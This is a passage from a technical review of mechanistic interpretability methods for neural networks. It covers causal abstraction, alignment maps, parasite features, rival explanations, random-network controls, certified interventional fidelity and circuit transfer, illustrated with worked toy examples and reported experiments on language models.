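| (4, 5, 6) | 0.6 | 10.8 | 15 |
| (1, 2, 3) with h1 swapped | 0.6 | 4.2 | 5.76 |
| (1, 2, 3) with h2 swapped | −0.6 | 10.8 | 15.24 |
| (1, 2, 3) with the S coordinate swapped | 3 | 9 | 12 |

In a real network, nobody knows the right rotation in advance. Distributed alignment search (DAS), which Geiger, Wu and colleagues introduced, learns it. Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, describe the procedure:

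1. Choose a layer and decide how many of the rotated coordinates each variable will occupy.
2. Pick a base input and a source input, and run the network on both.
3. Rotate the activations of both runs, replace the chosen coordinates of the base with those of the source, rotate back and let the base run continue.
4. Make the same swap in the causal model, and adjust the rotation so that the network becomes more likely to give the model's answer. The network's weights stay fixed.
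5. After many such adjustments, test the rotation on new swaps.

The rotation is one kind of alignment map, a reversible transformation that locates the causal model's variables in the network's activations. The usual score is interchange intervention accuracy, the share of test swaps on which the network gives the answer the causal model predicts. If the network gives the predicted answer on 940 of 1,000 swaps, the rotation's score is 94%.

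### The case for causal abstraction

A high score is stronger evidence than a probe's accuracy because it comes from intervention. It is also more informative than an ablation. Removing S from the addition network would show that S matters, but the causal model predicts the exact answer after a swap, 12, so the swap also tests the equation that uses S. The contrast between BERT and the BiLSTM shows that a proposed model can fail the test, which is necessary for the test to be useful.

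The search can also work on large language models. Sutter and colleagues cite Boundless DAS, a version by Wu and colleagues that learns how many coordinates to swap. Wu and colleagues used it to look for causal mechanisms in the language model Alpaca.

There are also theoretical arguments for causal abstraction. Lorenz and Tull say that an abstraction people can understand could be a "gold standard" for interpretability. They report that *Causal Abstraction*, a 2025 journal paper by Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues, argues that every method in mechanistic interpretability is best understood in these terms. An ablation, for instance, tests a small causal model with a variable for the removed part. Geiger, Harding and Icard (2025) defend the approach on philosophical grounds in *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation*. Lorenz and Tull summarise that paper as an account of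 computational explanation in general, so it covers more than neural networks.

These arguments support causal abstraction as a definition of what an explanation should achieve. But a high score from a learned alignment map doesn't guarantee that the network implements the proposed causal model, because the map itself may be performing some of the computation.

### How any network can match any algorithm

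Rotations are only one kind of alignment map. The definition permits any reversible transformation, and Sutter and colleagues prove that this makes it too easy to satisfy. They show that, with no restriction on the map, any network that solves a task can match any algorithm for it under five assumptions:

1. The possible inputs can be numbered one by one, as texts can.
2. Different inputs always produce different activations, in every layer.
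3. In every layer, some setting of the activations leads to each possible answer.
4. The network has enough layers and units to place the algorithm's variables in the right order, with at least one unit to spare in each layer.
5. The network solves the task.

The second assumption means no layer loses information about the input. An unrestricted map can therefore recover the input from the activations, compute the value of the algorithm's variable and store it in a separate coordinate. The third assumption lets the map turn the swapped coordinates back into activations that produce the answer the algorithm requires.

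This can go wrong, as it does in another XOR network, which computes whether exactly one of the switches x1 and x2 is on. Its last hidden layer has two units, p and q. Unit p already holds the answer, q is a copy of x2, and the network outputs p. A researcher wrongly proposes that this layer stores x1 and that the network combines it with x2 only afterwards.

Let the alignment map produce two coordinates, u and v, where u is 1 if exactly one of p and q is 1, and 0 otherwise, and v equals q. The map is reversible, and u always equals x1. Take a base run with x1 off and x2 on, and a source run with x1 on and x2 off.

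| | u | v | p | q | Output |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base run | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Source run | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Base run with u swapped | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |

The proposed algorithm also answers 0 after the swap, because both switches now count as on. The network and the algorithm agree in this way on all 16 pairs of inputs, so the wrong hypothesis scores 100%. The alignment map combines x1 with x2 when it converts u and v back into p and q. No rotation or other linear map can pass this test by swapping a single coordinate.

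The assumptions are fairly mild. Sutter and colleagues prove that the second holds almost surely for a transformer with random weights, if its numbers have unlimited precision. They acknowledge that the third can fail in theory, because some designs can't produce every output. The theorem shows only that a suitable map exists, and it may be impossible to learn that map from examples.

### Experiments with powerful maps

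Sutter and colleagues tested what maps can learn in practice. In one task, a small network received four items and had to classify them as true if the first two and the last two both matched or neither pair did, and false if only one pair matched. For example, A, A, B, B and A, B, C, D are true, but A, A, B, C is false. The network had three hidden layers of 16 units and was right more than 99% of the time.

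The researchers compared a map that left the neurons unchanged, a linear map (essentially a rotation), and a reversible neural network with 10 layers. They tested two algorithms that compare pairs. One stores whether each pair matches, and the other stores this only for the first pair. With the linear map, the scores for both algorithms dropped substantially at the tested network's third layer, which seemed to show that the variables were in earlier layers. With the neural network as the map, the scores were nearly perfect at every layer of the tested network, so the variables' apparent location depended on the map.

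In networks with random weights, the most complex maps scored over 80% at the first layer for the algorithm that stores both comparisons. Leaving the activations alone would score about 50%, because half the swaps should not change the answer. The theorem doesn't apply to these networks, because they could not do the task, but the maps still produced a good match.

A third algorithm stores the first item itself, and its score stayed around 50% with every kind of map, including the powerful ones. The neural map scored over 99% on its training examples when trained on only 1,000 swaps, but no more than 55% when trained on 1.28 million. It apparently lacked the capacity for the complicated function that the theorem describes.

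The second task used Pythia language models with 31 million to 410 million parameters. Given "Friends Juana and Kristi found a mango at the bar. Kristi gave it to", a model should continue with "Juana". The proposed algorithm uses a single intermediate variable to record whether the giver was named first or second, then outputs the other name.

Only the two larger models learned the task, but neural maps could align the algorithm with models of all four sizes. With random weights, the match was perfect at every size. After training, the match was weaker for the two smallest models, possibly because their activations had become harder for the map to use.

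The 410-million-parameter model began to learn the task around training step 3,000. An eight-layer map gave nearly perfect scores throughout training, including before the first step. Linear maps' scores rose roughly in line with the model's accuracy and were nearly perfect only once training was complete. The researchers repeated the test with five differently initialised models. One never learned the task, and they could not find a good map for another. They found perfect matches for the other three.

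### Restricting the maps

One reply is that researchers must restrict the alignment maps. Sutter and colleagues agree that an unrestricted search is uninformative, and they recommend linear maps when researchers have reason to think the network stores the relevant information linearly. The Pythia results favour this choice, since the scores from linear maps tracked what the model could do.

Some information isn't stored linearly. Sutter and colleagues cite Engels and colleagues, who found that language models represent the days of the week on a circle, and Kantamneni and Tegmark, who found numbers on a helix. A search restricted to linear representations could miss a real variable of this kind, while a more flexible search might find one that isn't there. Sutter and colleagues call this the non-linear representation dilemma. They see no principled way to decide how much complexity to allow,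 and note that the older debate about the capacity of probes ended without one.

Testing a map on new material helps. In the main Pythia experiment, the test sentences were new but could reuse names from the training sentences. When Sutter and colleagues tested with entirely different names, the neural map no longer worked on the random network. On the trained network, it still scored perfectly, and the linear map did reasonably well. Evidently, the map for the random network had learned something about particular names, while the trained network contained a distinction that carried over to new names.

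This is a good reason to separate training and test material carefully. But linear maps sometimes scored higher than the model's accuracy on the task, so they may also have learned part of the task themselves.

### The dispute over illusions

An earlier dispute concerned errors that can occur even with rotations. Makelov and colleagues (2024) showed that a swap can change the output through a route the network doesn't normally use, and called the result an interpretability illusion (recounted in *Parasite Features*, Sutter, Yao and colleagues, 2026).

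For example, suppose a layer has two units. The first is −3 for one kind of input and 3 for the other, but no later layer uses it. The second can affect the output but is dormant, meaning it stays at 0 on every ordinary input. Rotating by 45 degrees gives coordinates proportional to the sum and the difference of the two units. Take the state (−3, 0), whose sum and difference are both −3, and replace its sum with 3, the sum for (3, 0). The only state with a sum of 3 and a difference of −3 is (0, 3). The swap has therefore activated the dormant unit and may change the output, even though the unit that distinguishes the inputs has no influence on it.

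Makelov and colleagues regard such results as unfaithful because they depend on the network's null space, the directions that have no effect on later layers. Wu and colleagues (2024) replied that using those directions isn't a fault in itself. Suppose a network stores singular as (−1, −1) and plural as (1, 1) in two units, and only the second unit affects later layers. The variable lies along the diagonal, which has a component in the null space because it includes the first unit. Swapping along the diagonal is still a reasonable way to change the variable. Wu and colleagues also argued that the illusions may result from particular ways of evaluating a swap, and that whether they count as illusions depends on the definition of causality.

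The reply shows that a result isn't discredited just because it involves ignored directions. The first example is still not a good explanation, because its swap creates a dependence that no ordinary run contains. Geiger was an author on both papers, so the dispute was partly among people who use the method.

### Parasite features

Sutter, Yao and colleagues describe a wider problem that can occur without a dormant unit. A map can combine a direction that distinguishes the inputs with an unrelated direction that affects the output. They call the result a parasite feature.

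Suppose a layer holds two coordinates, (gender, number). Gender is −3 for "man" and 3 for "woman", and no later layer uses it. Number is −1 for singular and 1 for plural, and the network chooses "are" when number is positive and "is" when it is negative. A researcher swaps the same diagonal coordinate as before to test the false rule that masculine subjects take "is" and feminine subjects take "are".

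| Swap | State before | Source state | State after | Verb |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Man" receives the value from "woman" | (−3, −1) | (3, −1) | (0, 2) | are |
| "Woman" receives the value from "man" | (3, −1) | (−3, −1) | (0, −4) | is |

In the first row, the sum changes from −4 to 2 and the difference stays at −2, which gives (0, 2). Both subjects were singular, but the verb becomes plural. Both swaps give the answer the rule predicts, although gender does not affect the verb.

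Ordinary runs reveal the mistake here, because the intact network continues "The woman next to the counter" with "is". A false rule would be harder to detect if it gave the right answers on ordinary runs.

The rotation works in this example because the two gender values are far apart. If gender were only −0.5 or 0.5, the first swap would give (0, −0.5), and the verb would stay singular. A linear map that can stretch as well as rotate avoids this problem. It can use gender as the coordinate to swap and number − 2 × gender as the coordinate to keep. The state (−0.5, −1) then becomes (0.5, 1), and the verb is plural again.

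The stretch must be large enough to push the number across the boundary when the genders differ, and small enough not to when they are the same. Sutter and colleagues prove that a suitable linear map exists if

gap / spread > (largest steering value + steering threshold) / (2 × separation)

Suppose number is always −1 or 1, and the verb is reliably singular below −0.5 and plural above 0.5. The gap, which is the distance from an ordinary value to the nearer threshold, is then 0.5. Suppose also that gender is always more than 0.4 from zero (the separation) and varies by at most 0.2 among subjects of the same gender (the spread). The left side of the condition is 0.5 / 0.2 = 2.5 and the right side is (1 + 0.5) / 0.8, or about 1.9, so the condition holds. The stretch of 2 in the example lies between these two limits.

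For swaps between subjects of the same gender, the proof shows that the answer stays the same. This matches the proposed rule only if the intact network already followed that rule. An addition network that gives correct sums meets this requirement, but the network with the gender rule doesn't. Sutter and colleagues also prove a version for rotations, which needs the inputs to be further apart because rotations can't increase the distances between them.

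### Parasites in language models

Sutter and colleagues looked for the gender rule in real models by training maps on 400 pairs of sentences and testing them on 50 others. All the sentences had singular subjects. One kind of map was a pure rotation. The other also applied a linear transformation to two of the rotated coordinates, a small addition in a model with hundreds of dimensions or more. In Pythia-1B, the second kind gave strong effects in many layers, clearly stronger than those from rotation alone.

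They repeated the experiment in two other models and measured how much a swap raised the odds of the verb the rule predicts. The scores are logarithms, so a score of 2 means the odds rise about sevenfold.

| Model | Best score with a rotation | Best score with the added linear step |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Medium | 2.53 | 2.46 |
| Qwen2-1.5B | 2.03 | 2.83 |

For comparison, real agreement between a subject's number and its verb scored 4.3 in Pythia-1B. The false rule has a weaker effect, but a score of 2.83 still means the odds rise about 17-fold. In GPT-2 Medium, rotations did as well as the more flexible maps, so restricting the search to rotations is not a reliable safeguard.

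The second case is more worrying than the gender rule because the proposed variable, the carry in addition, is plausible and comes from an established benchmark for interpretability methods. The model is Llama 3.1 8B, which gets over 99% of two-digit sums right. The proposed algorithm adds the units, records whether to carry a one, and uses the carry when it adds the tens. For 27 + 64 = 91 the carry is 1, and for 18 + 11 = 29 it is 0. If the model uses this algorithm, copying the carry from the second sum into the first should change its answer from 91 to 81.

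Rotations had failed to find the carry variable. Adding a linear step, trained on 34,400 pairs of sums, made the swaps produce the predicted changes, most reliably at layer 20. From the score alone, a researcher would conclude that the more flexible map had found the carry.

### Checks for parasites

To check this, Sutter and colleagues moved activations to many points in the two-dimensional space that the map had found and recorded how the answers changed. For the real rule of number agreement, singular and plural sentences already lay in the regions that produced singular and plural verbs. Sums with and without a carry, by contrast, were separated along one diagonal, but moving activations along that diagonal did not change the answer. Answers rose or fell by 10 only when activations moved along the other diagonal. The gender rule gave the same pattern.

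Sutter and colleagues next removed those two dimensions from layer 20. Accuracy fell from 99.1% to 98.8%, compared with an average of 99.12% after removing two random dimensions. If all pairs of units digits are equally likely, 45 of the 100 pairs require a carry, so losing the carry should have lowered accuracy far more. But the network might have compensated for the removal, so they treat this result as strong evidence rather than proof.

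Another check is to test whether the same kind of map can also fit an absurd causal model. The researchers trained maps to use the carry to change the answer by 1, by 2 and so on up to 9, instead of by 10. Every version succeeded on at least 96.6% of swaps. Nothing in ordinary addition would make a carry change a sum by 7, so success with 10 is weak evidence that the network uses the carry to change the answer by 10.

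Llama may still have a carry variable, stored in a non-linear form that these maps can't isolate. The definition of "parasite" is also incomplete, because Sutter and colleagues don't fully formalize what makes two directions causally unrelated. They count two directions as unrelated if the directions concern unrelated properties, such as gender and number, or if moving along one doesn't shift the boundary that the other controls.

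Testing on new words exposed the map for the random Pythia network, but it doesn't reliably expose a parasite. In another experiment, Llama classified the sentiment of sentences such as "The concert was impressive and rewarding". Sutter and colleagues trained a map to make the classification depend on whether the subject was entertainment or food. When they tested it on nouns and adjectives that weren't in the training data, swaps between the two categories still made the intended answer about 37 times more probable relative to the other. The model distinguishes entertainment from food and has a direction that controls its classification, so both parts of the parasite carry over to new words.

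## What interventions leave undetermined

Even if an intervention avoids parasite features and changes exactly what the researcher intended, it may not settle which explanation is right, because a rival explanation can predict the same result.

### Rival explanations

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* gives a small example. The input X is 0 or 1. Two units, A and B, each copy X, and the output is 1 if at least one of them is 1. A researcher tests a candidate circuit by setting every unit outside it to zero and comparing the output with the intact network's.

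| Units kept | Output when X = 0 | Output when X = 1 | Same as the intact network? |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0 | No |
| A | 0 | 1 | Yes |
| B | 0 | 1 | Yes |
| A and B | 0 | 1 | Yes |

Three circuits pass. The researcher has already tried both values of X, so no further inputs can distinguish them. Preferring the smallest circuit doesn't help either, since A and B are interchangeable.

A different intervention distinguishes these circuits. If the researcher sets A to 1 while X is 0, the network outputs 1. The circuit that contains only B predicts 0, because A isn't part of it. Setting B to 1 rules out the circuit that contains only A in the same way, which leaves the circuit with both units. An explanation is identifiable if it fits the evidence and no other explanation fits equally well. Here the full circuit is identifiable from interventions on A and B, but not from the ablation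 test alone.

This case is easy because the researcher knows where both routes are. In a large network, a second route may operate only on some inputs, and nobody knows in advance which interventions would reveal it.

In 2025, Méloux and colleagues exhaustively searched toy networks for competing explanations of the same behaviour. According to *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability*, they found many incompatible explanations, even in random networks. This happened both when they started by finding a circuit and when they started with an algorithm and looked for a place where it might fit. Many circuits remained after they selected for both faithfulness and small size. Exhaustive searches are feasible only in tiny networks, so the results show that competing explanations exist but not how common they are in large models.

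In *Same behavior, different mechanism*, He, Wu and colleagues (2026) ran a partial search in larger networks: GPT-2 Small and five models with the same architecture that differed from each other only in their random starting point. Each model had to complete sentences such as "Mary and John went to the shop. John gave a drink to" with the right name. In each model, they took the 14 most influential of the 144 attention heads and tested all 16,384 subsets on 2,048 pairs of prompts. A subset succeeded on a pair if copying its activations from one prompt into the other changed the answer to the one the first prompt implied.

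GPT-2 Small needed three heads to reach the required success rate, and the other five models needed two. He and colleagues tested all 144 heads singly and in pairs, and exactly one pair was enough in each of those five models. A demanding test can therefore identify a unique smallest circuit, but it does not show what the heads in that circuit compute.

Other tests are more permissive. Asiaee evaluated circuits of 3, 7, 9, 11 and 13 heads in GPT-2 Small on the same task by restoring their normal activations during a run on an altered prompt. Each circuit recovered between 96% and 97% of the original behaviour on average, so a researcher using this measure could defend any of the five.

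One reply is that an explanation can be useful without being unique. In the network with two copies of X, the circuit that contains only A predicts every output correctly, which is enough for someone who only wants predictions. It would mislead someone who wanted to switch the behaviour off, because removing A alone doesn't change the output. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* accepts that explanations should serve a purpose, but recommends reporting every explanation that fits instead of picking one. Here, that would mean reporting that either unit is enough. Researchers who believe that a network implements one true algorithm need identifiability even more, because their evidence has to single out that algorithm.

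### Random networks as controls

Probes and flexible alignment maps can both succeed on networks with random weights, as earlier examples showed. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* proposes using such networks as a formal control:

1. Apply the method to the trained network and record its score.
2. Randomise the network's weights many times and apply the same method to each random version.
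3. Count how many random versions score at least as high as the trained network.

The p-value is then

p = (1 + number of random versions that score at least as high) / (1 + number of random versions)

If 3 of 100 random versions match or beat the trained network, p = 4/101, or about 0.04. With 20 random versions, the smallest possible p is 1/21, or about 0.048, so 20 can be enough to get below the usual threshold of 0.05.

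The score can be a probe's accuracy, a circuit's faithfulness or the share of swaps that give the predicted answer. The published examples use probes. In one, sentiment probes did better than guessing at every layer of BERT, but the test could not distinguish the trained network from 100 random versions at any layer. For parts of speech, it could do so only at the middle layers.

BERT's other layers still hold information about parts of speech, but much of it comes from the individual words and is still present when the layers are random. Comparing the trained layers with random ones helps separate this information from what training added.

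Researchers studying how the small language model Pythia-160M represents the location of places kept the trained activations for individual words and randomised only the later layers. Probes on the word activations alone accounted for about 45% of the variation in latitude and longitude. After the random layers, the figure fell to about 38%. The trained layers did better than the random ones, most clearly towards the end of the network, so the model adds to its representation of space, but much of what the probes found was already in the word activations.

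*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* acknowledges that beating random networks is a weak test. Passing it shows that not every network of the same design would have scored as well, but it doesn't rule out a rival explanation of the trained network. The test would probably also miss a parasite feature, because such a feature can combine two directions that the network learned.

### What 300 tests can cover

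A causal model predicts the effects of combinations of interventions as well as single ones. If each of 100 components can be swapped or left alone, there are 2^100 combinations (about 1.3 × 10^30), and a researcher can try only a tiny fraction of them.

Suppose 300 randomly chosen combinations all give the predicted answer. If the average failure rate were 1%, the chance of seeing no failures would be 0.99^300, or about 4.9%. The researcher can therefore say with 95% confidence that the average failure rate is below about 1%.

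The bound does not limit how bad the worst case can be. Even a 1% failure rate among all the combinations would mean about 10^28 failures. A single disastrous combination would have almost no effect on the average, and 300 random tests would almost certainly miss it.

The average also depends on how the researcher chooses the combinations. If each component has a 50% chance of being swapped, nearly every test swaps between 35 and 65 of the 100. The chance that a test swaps exactly one component is about 8 × 10^−29, so the results provide no direct evidence about single swaps. If the chance is 10%, nearly every test swaps fewer than 20 components, and the results provide no direct evidence about swapping many at once.

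### Certified interventional fidelity

Asiaee's method, certified interventional fidelity, makes these choices part of the claim. The researcher first states how inputs and interventions will be sampled and how each test will be scored from 0 to 1. The method then gives a confidence interval for the average score under that sampling rule.

Researchers often check their results as they go and stop when the numbers look good. The calculation for 300 tests is then invalid, because it assumes the researcher fixed the number of tests in advance. Asiaee therefore uses confidence sequences, which are intervals that hold at every point in the experiment simultaneously, with 95% confidence overall. A researcher can check them after every test and stop at any time without making them invalid.

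The simplest version uses Hoeffding's inequality, which requires only that scores lie between 0 and 1. It gives wide intervals because it doesn't account for how little the scores vary. A second version works like a series of bets against each possible failure rate, m, starting with a capital of 1. At full stake, each success multiplies the capital by 1 + m/2, and each failure multiplies it by 1 − (1 − m)/2. If m is the true failure rate, the bets are fair, and the chance that the capital ever reaches 20 is at most 1 in 20. The method rules out any m for which the capital reaches 20.

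With 300 successes in a row, Asiaee's formulas and the exact calculation give these upper limits on the failure rate:

| Method | Can the researcher stop at any time? | Upper limit |
|---|---|---|
| Exact calculation for pass-or-fail tests | No | 1.0% |
| Hoeffding interval | No | 7.8% |
| Hoeffding sequence | Yes | 16.1% |
| Betting sequence | Yes | 2.0% |

The freedom to stop early costs little with the betting sequence, but a great deal with Hoeffding's inequality.

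Asiaee applied the method to a network that recognises handwritten digits. Several procedures reduced a layer of 512 units to 256. One kept the units whose activations varied most, another replaced the removed units with linear combinations of the others, and a third chose units at random. Each test swapped some of the remaining units between two runs and checked whether the reduced and original networks gave the same answer.

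| How the 256 units were chosen | Agreement, 10% chance of swapping each unit | Agreement, 50% chance |
|---|---|---|
| Largest variation | 99.0% | 68.9% |
| Linear replacement | 98.4% | 55.9% |
| At random | 95.4% | 52.1% |

With a 10% chance, the betting sequence certified at least 90% agreement for all three, after 64, 93 and 249 tests respectively. With a 50% chance, none came close to certification. A valid certificate may not mean much, since keeping a random half of the units was enough to get one (bottom row).

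The method also lets researchers target likely failures without biasing the estimate. Suppose 1% of the declared interventions alter a certain unit, and these are the only ones that fail. A researcher who notices this might sample from the declared interventions half the time and alter that unit the other half. About 50.5% of tests would then fail. To correct for this, the method weights each test by its declared probability divided by its actual probability. Each failing test gets a weight of 0.01/0.505, or about 0.02, which brings the estimate back to 1%. Focusing on likely failures is better for finding them than for certifying a good explanation. For the top row of the table, it roughly doubled the number of tests needed, from 64 to 131.

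Testing many candidates can also produce false positives. If a researcher tests 144 useless heads, each with a 5% chance of error, about seven will look useful by luck. Asiaee's simplest correction divides the 5% by the number of candidates.

None of this shows which explanation is right. Asiaee says the method reliably estimates a chosen quantity but can't show that the chosen abstraction captures the network's causal structure. In the network with two copies of X, the explanation "only A" would pass the ablation test as easily as "A and B".

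### Which claims tests can settle

He and colleagues ask how many tests a claim needs and whether any number would be enough. Their answer depends on the nearest rival, meaning the network most similar to the real one for which the claim is false. On average, a procedure that is sure to certify a true claim needs at least this many tests:

minimum number of tests = ln(1/α) / D

Here α is the permitted chance of certifying a false claim, and D is the average information one test gives against the nearest rival under the best mix of available tests.

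The closest alternative to the claim that fewer than 1% of tests fail is that exactly 1% fail. If the real network never fails, each test gives −ln(0.99) = 0.01005 units of information against that alternative. With α = 0.05, the minimum is 2.996 / 0.01005, or about 298 tests, which agrees with the calculation for 300.

The number of tests needed rises steeply as the true success rate approaches the threshold. Certifying that a set of heads succeeds on more than 90% of swaps takes at least about 1,260 tests if the true rate is 92%, and at least about 5,230 if it is 91%. He and colleagues' audits of GPT-2 models and a recurrent network (one that feeds its activations back into itself) took between 3.5 and 19 times the minimum number of tests.

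If D is zero, no number of tests is enough. He and colleagues built one network of four noisy units with loops and another in which signals travel only forwards. The two respond identically to every input when the answer emerges, so tests that read only the answer cannot tell them apart. Recording one internal unit, however, gives odds of 20 to 1 in favour of the right network after about 17 trials.

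Recordings can also fit two explanations equally well, so that only an intervention can distinguish them. In another of their examples, the recorded activity depends on two hidden units only through the product of their fidelities, which measure how reliably each unit works. Fidelities of 0.4 and 0.8 would give the same recordings as 0.5 and 0.64, because both products are 0.32. Setting one hidden unit directly can distinguish the two cases, but collecting more recordings can't.

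### Components that compensate

As the BERT experiments suggested, ablation can miss a real cause when other components compensate for the removal. McGrath and colleagues called this compensation the hydra effect.

Removing A can leave the output unchanged for two reasons, which need different tests. In the network with two copies of X, B is already active when the researcher removes A. A true backup is inactive until it is needed. Suppose B is 1 only when X is 1 and A is 0. On a normal run with X = 1, A is 1, B is 0 and the output is 1. If the researcher removes A, B becomes 1 and the output stays the same. Removing A while holding B at its normal value of 0 changes the output to 0, which reveals A's direct effect. This test wouldn't help with two copies, because B's normal value is already 1.

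Compensation can also hide an arrow between two concepts. If removing "oval" leaves face detection intact, the network may still use ovals but have a second way to detect faces.

Vaidvanathan, Arbour and colleagues (2026), in *The Curse of Multiple Mediators*, show how comparing two kinds of swap can reveal such dependence. Both use a normal prompt and an altered one. In noising, the researcher runs the normal prompt but gives one component its activation from the altered prompt. In denoising, the researcher runs the altered prompt but restores the component's normal activation. The difference between the two effects is the interaction:

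interaction = drop in the output from noising − rise in the output from denoising

Here are three simple networks in which A and B are both 1 on the normal prompt and 0 on the altered one:

| Output | Drop when A is noised | Rise when A is denoised | Interaction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 if A or B is 1 | 0 | 1 | −1 |
| A + B | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 1 only if A and B are both 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |

A is a cause of the output in all three networks, but it looks irrelevant under noising in the first and under denoising in the third.

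Both errors occur in GPT-2 Small on the task with Mary and John. Heads called name movers help produce the right name, and backup heads take over when the name movers are removed. Noising a backup head alone has little effect, so the original researchers found these heads only by removing groups of heads they already suspected of doing the same job. Denoising misses different heads, including some that detect repeated words, because they are useful only when other heads are working normally.

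How much the two methods disagree depends on the prompts. When the altered prompt only swapped the two names, the rankings of GPT-2 Small's heads by noising and denoising had a correlation of 0.919. When the prompts differed more, the correlation fell to 0.509, and in GPT-2 Medium it was as low as 0.15. Vaidvanathan and colleagues prove that the interaction is limited by how much the component's activation changes, how much the rest of the network changes, and how far later processing departs from simple addition. Similar prompts therefore give more consistent results, but they test a smaller range of behaviour.

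Measuring each head's effect separately doesn't predict what happens when several heads change together. In GPT-2 Small, noising the 26 heads of a well-known circuit for choosing the right name in a sentence lowered that name's score relative to the wrong one by 4.7. Noising all 144 heads lowered it by only 3.68. With the circuit disabled, the other heads' normal activations evidently made the answer worse, so noising them too restored some of the lost score. No ranking of single heads would reveal this. Testing groups directly soon takes a lot of compute, since 144 heads form 10,296 pairs and 487,344 groups of three.

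The problem may also be easy to miss when researchers check their methods. Some benchmarks use small transformers compiled from known programs, so the correct circuit is known in advance. Vaidvanathan and colleagues found no meaningful interaction in 99 of 129 such programs. Recovering those circuits correctly therefore does little to test a method on the kind of dependence found in GPT-2.

They propose running both kinds of swap and reporting the interaction instead of trying to remove it. A large negative value suggests that something else can do the same job, and a large positive one suggests that the component depends on others. The interaction is a useful warning sign that takes a little extra computation, but it doesn't identify the other components.

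### Transfer to new inputs and networks

A result about one set of prompts may not hold for another. Joshi and colleagues argue that a causal claim should therefore specify the quantity it concerns, the interventions that support it, and the explanations that the evidence cannot distinguish.

They apply this to refusal, in which a language model declines a request. If replacing the activations at one layer makes the model refuse more often, the evidence supports a claim about that replacement on the tested prompts. It does not establish that the layer contains the refusal mechanism, or that the same change would work against new attempts to bypass the model's safeguards. If every harmful prompt in the test is also oddly phrased, the test cannot separate the two properties, as with honesty and formality earlier, and the claim should include both as possible explanations.

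Joshi and colleagues compare such cases to two iron filings, one of them magnetised. Looking at or weighing the filings can't show which is which, but testing them with a magnet can. Similarly, prompts that are harmful but plainly worded would help distinguish the two explanations of refusal.

They also recommend methods from causal representation learning, which studies when data determine hidden variables uniquely. One of these, the sparse shift autoencoder, learns from pairs of texts that differ in a few concepts. If its assumptions hold, it recovers the concepts that vary, apart from their order and scale. But if sentiment and topic always change together in the data, it can't separate them. The method's assumptions are also hard to check in a model trained on ordinary text.

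Stating a claim more precisely also makes it easier to predict where it will hold. Suppose a circuit reproduces a model's answer on 98% of short sentences and 60% of long ones. If 10% of the test sentences are long, the overall score is 94%. On a new dataset in which half are long, the expected score is 79%. This prediction assumes that the success rate for each length stays the same, which may not be true if the new sentences also differ in subject or style.

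Several studies have found that circuits transfer poorly. Joshi and colleagues cite Miller and others (2024), who suppressed a behaviour on the test set by ablating a circuit but found that the circuit was brittle when the inputs changed. They also cite Tan and others (2024), who found that changing activations along the direction used by an accurate probe did not reliably change the model's behaviour. These examples show that transfer can fail, but they don't establish how often it does.

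A circuit may not transfer to another network either, even one that does the task equally well. He and colleagues trained 30 recurrent networks to report whether a sequence contained an odd or even number of ones, and all reached 100% accuracy. The smallest set of units that carried the answer on at least 90% of swaps had two units in ten of the networks, three in nineteen and four in one. Two language models, with 1.5 and 3 billion parameters, both recalled a set of facts perfectly, but one used a circuit of two attention heads and the other used three.

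Further training can change the circuit as well. In one language model, the number of heads needed to reach 95% went from two to three and back during the second half of training. A circuit found in one version of a model may therefore no longer describe the next, even if the model's answers have not changed.

Researchers can repeat the test on each new version. He and colleagues tried this kind of audit on seven language models with up to 7.6 billion parameters. They wrote down each claim and the resources they expected its audit to need in advance, and certified 220 of 223 claims, 89% of them within the predicted range. These results are evidence that such checks are practical. Because the audits cover specific claims about circuits and one refusal mechanism, they don't show that the circuits are complete explanations.
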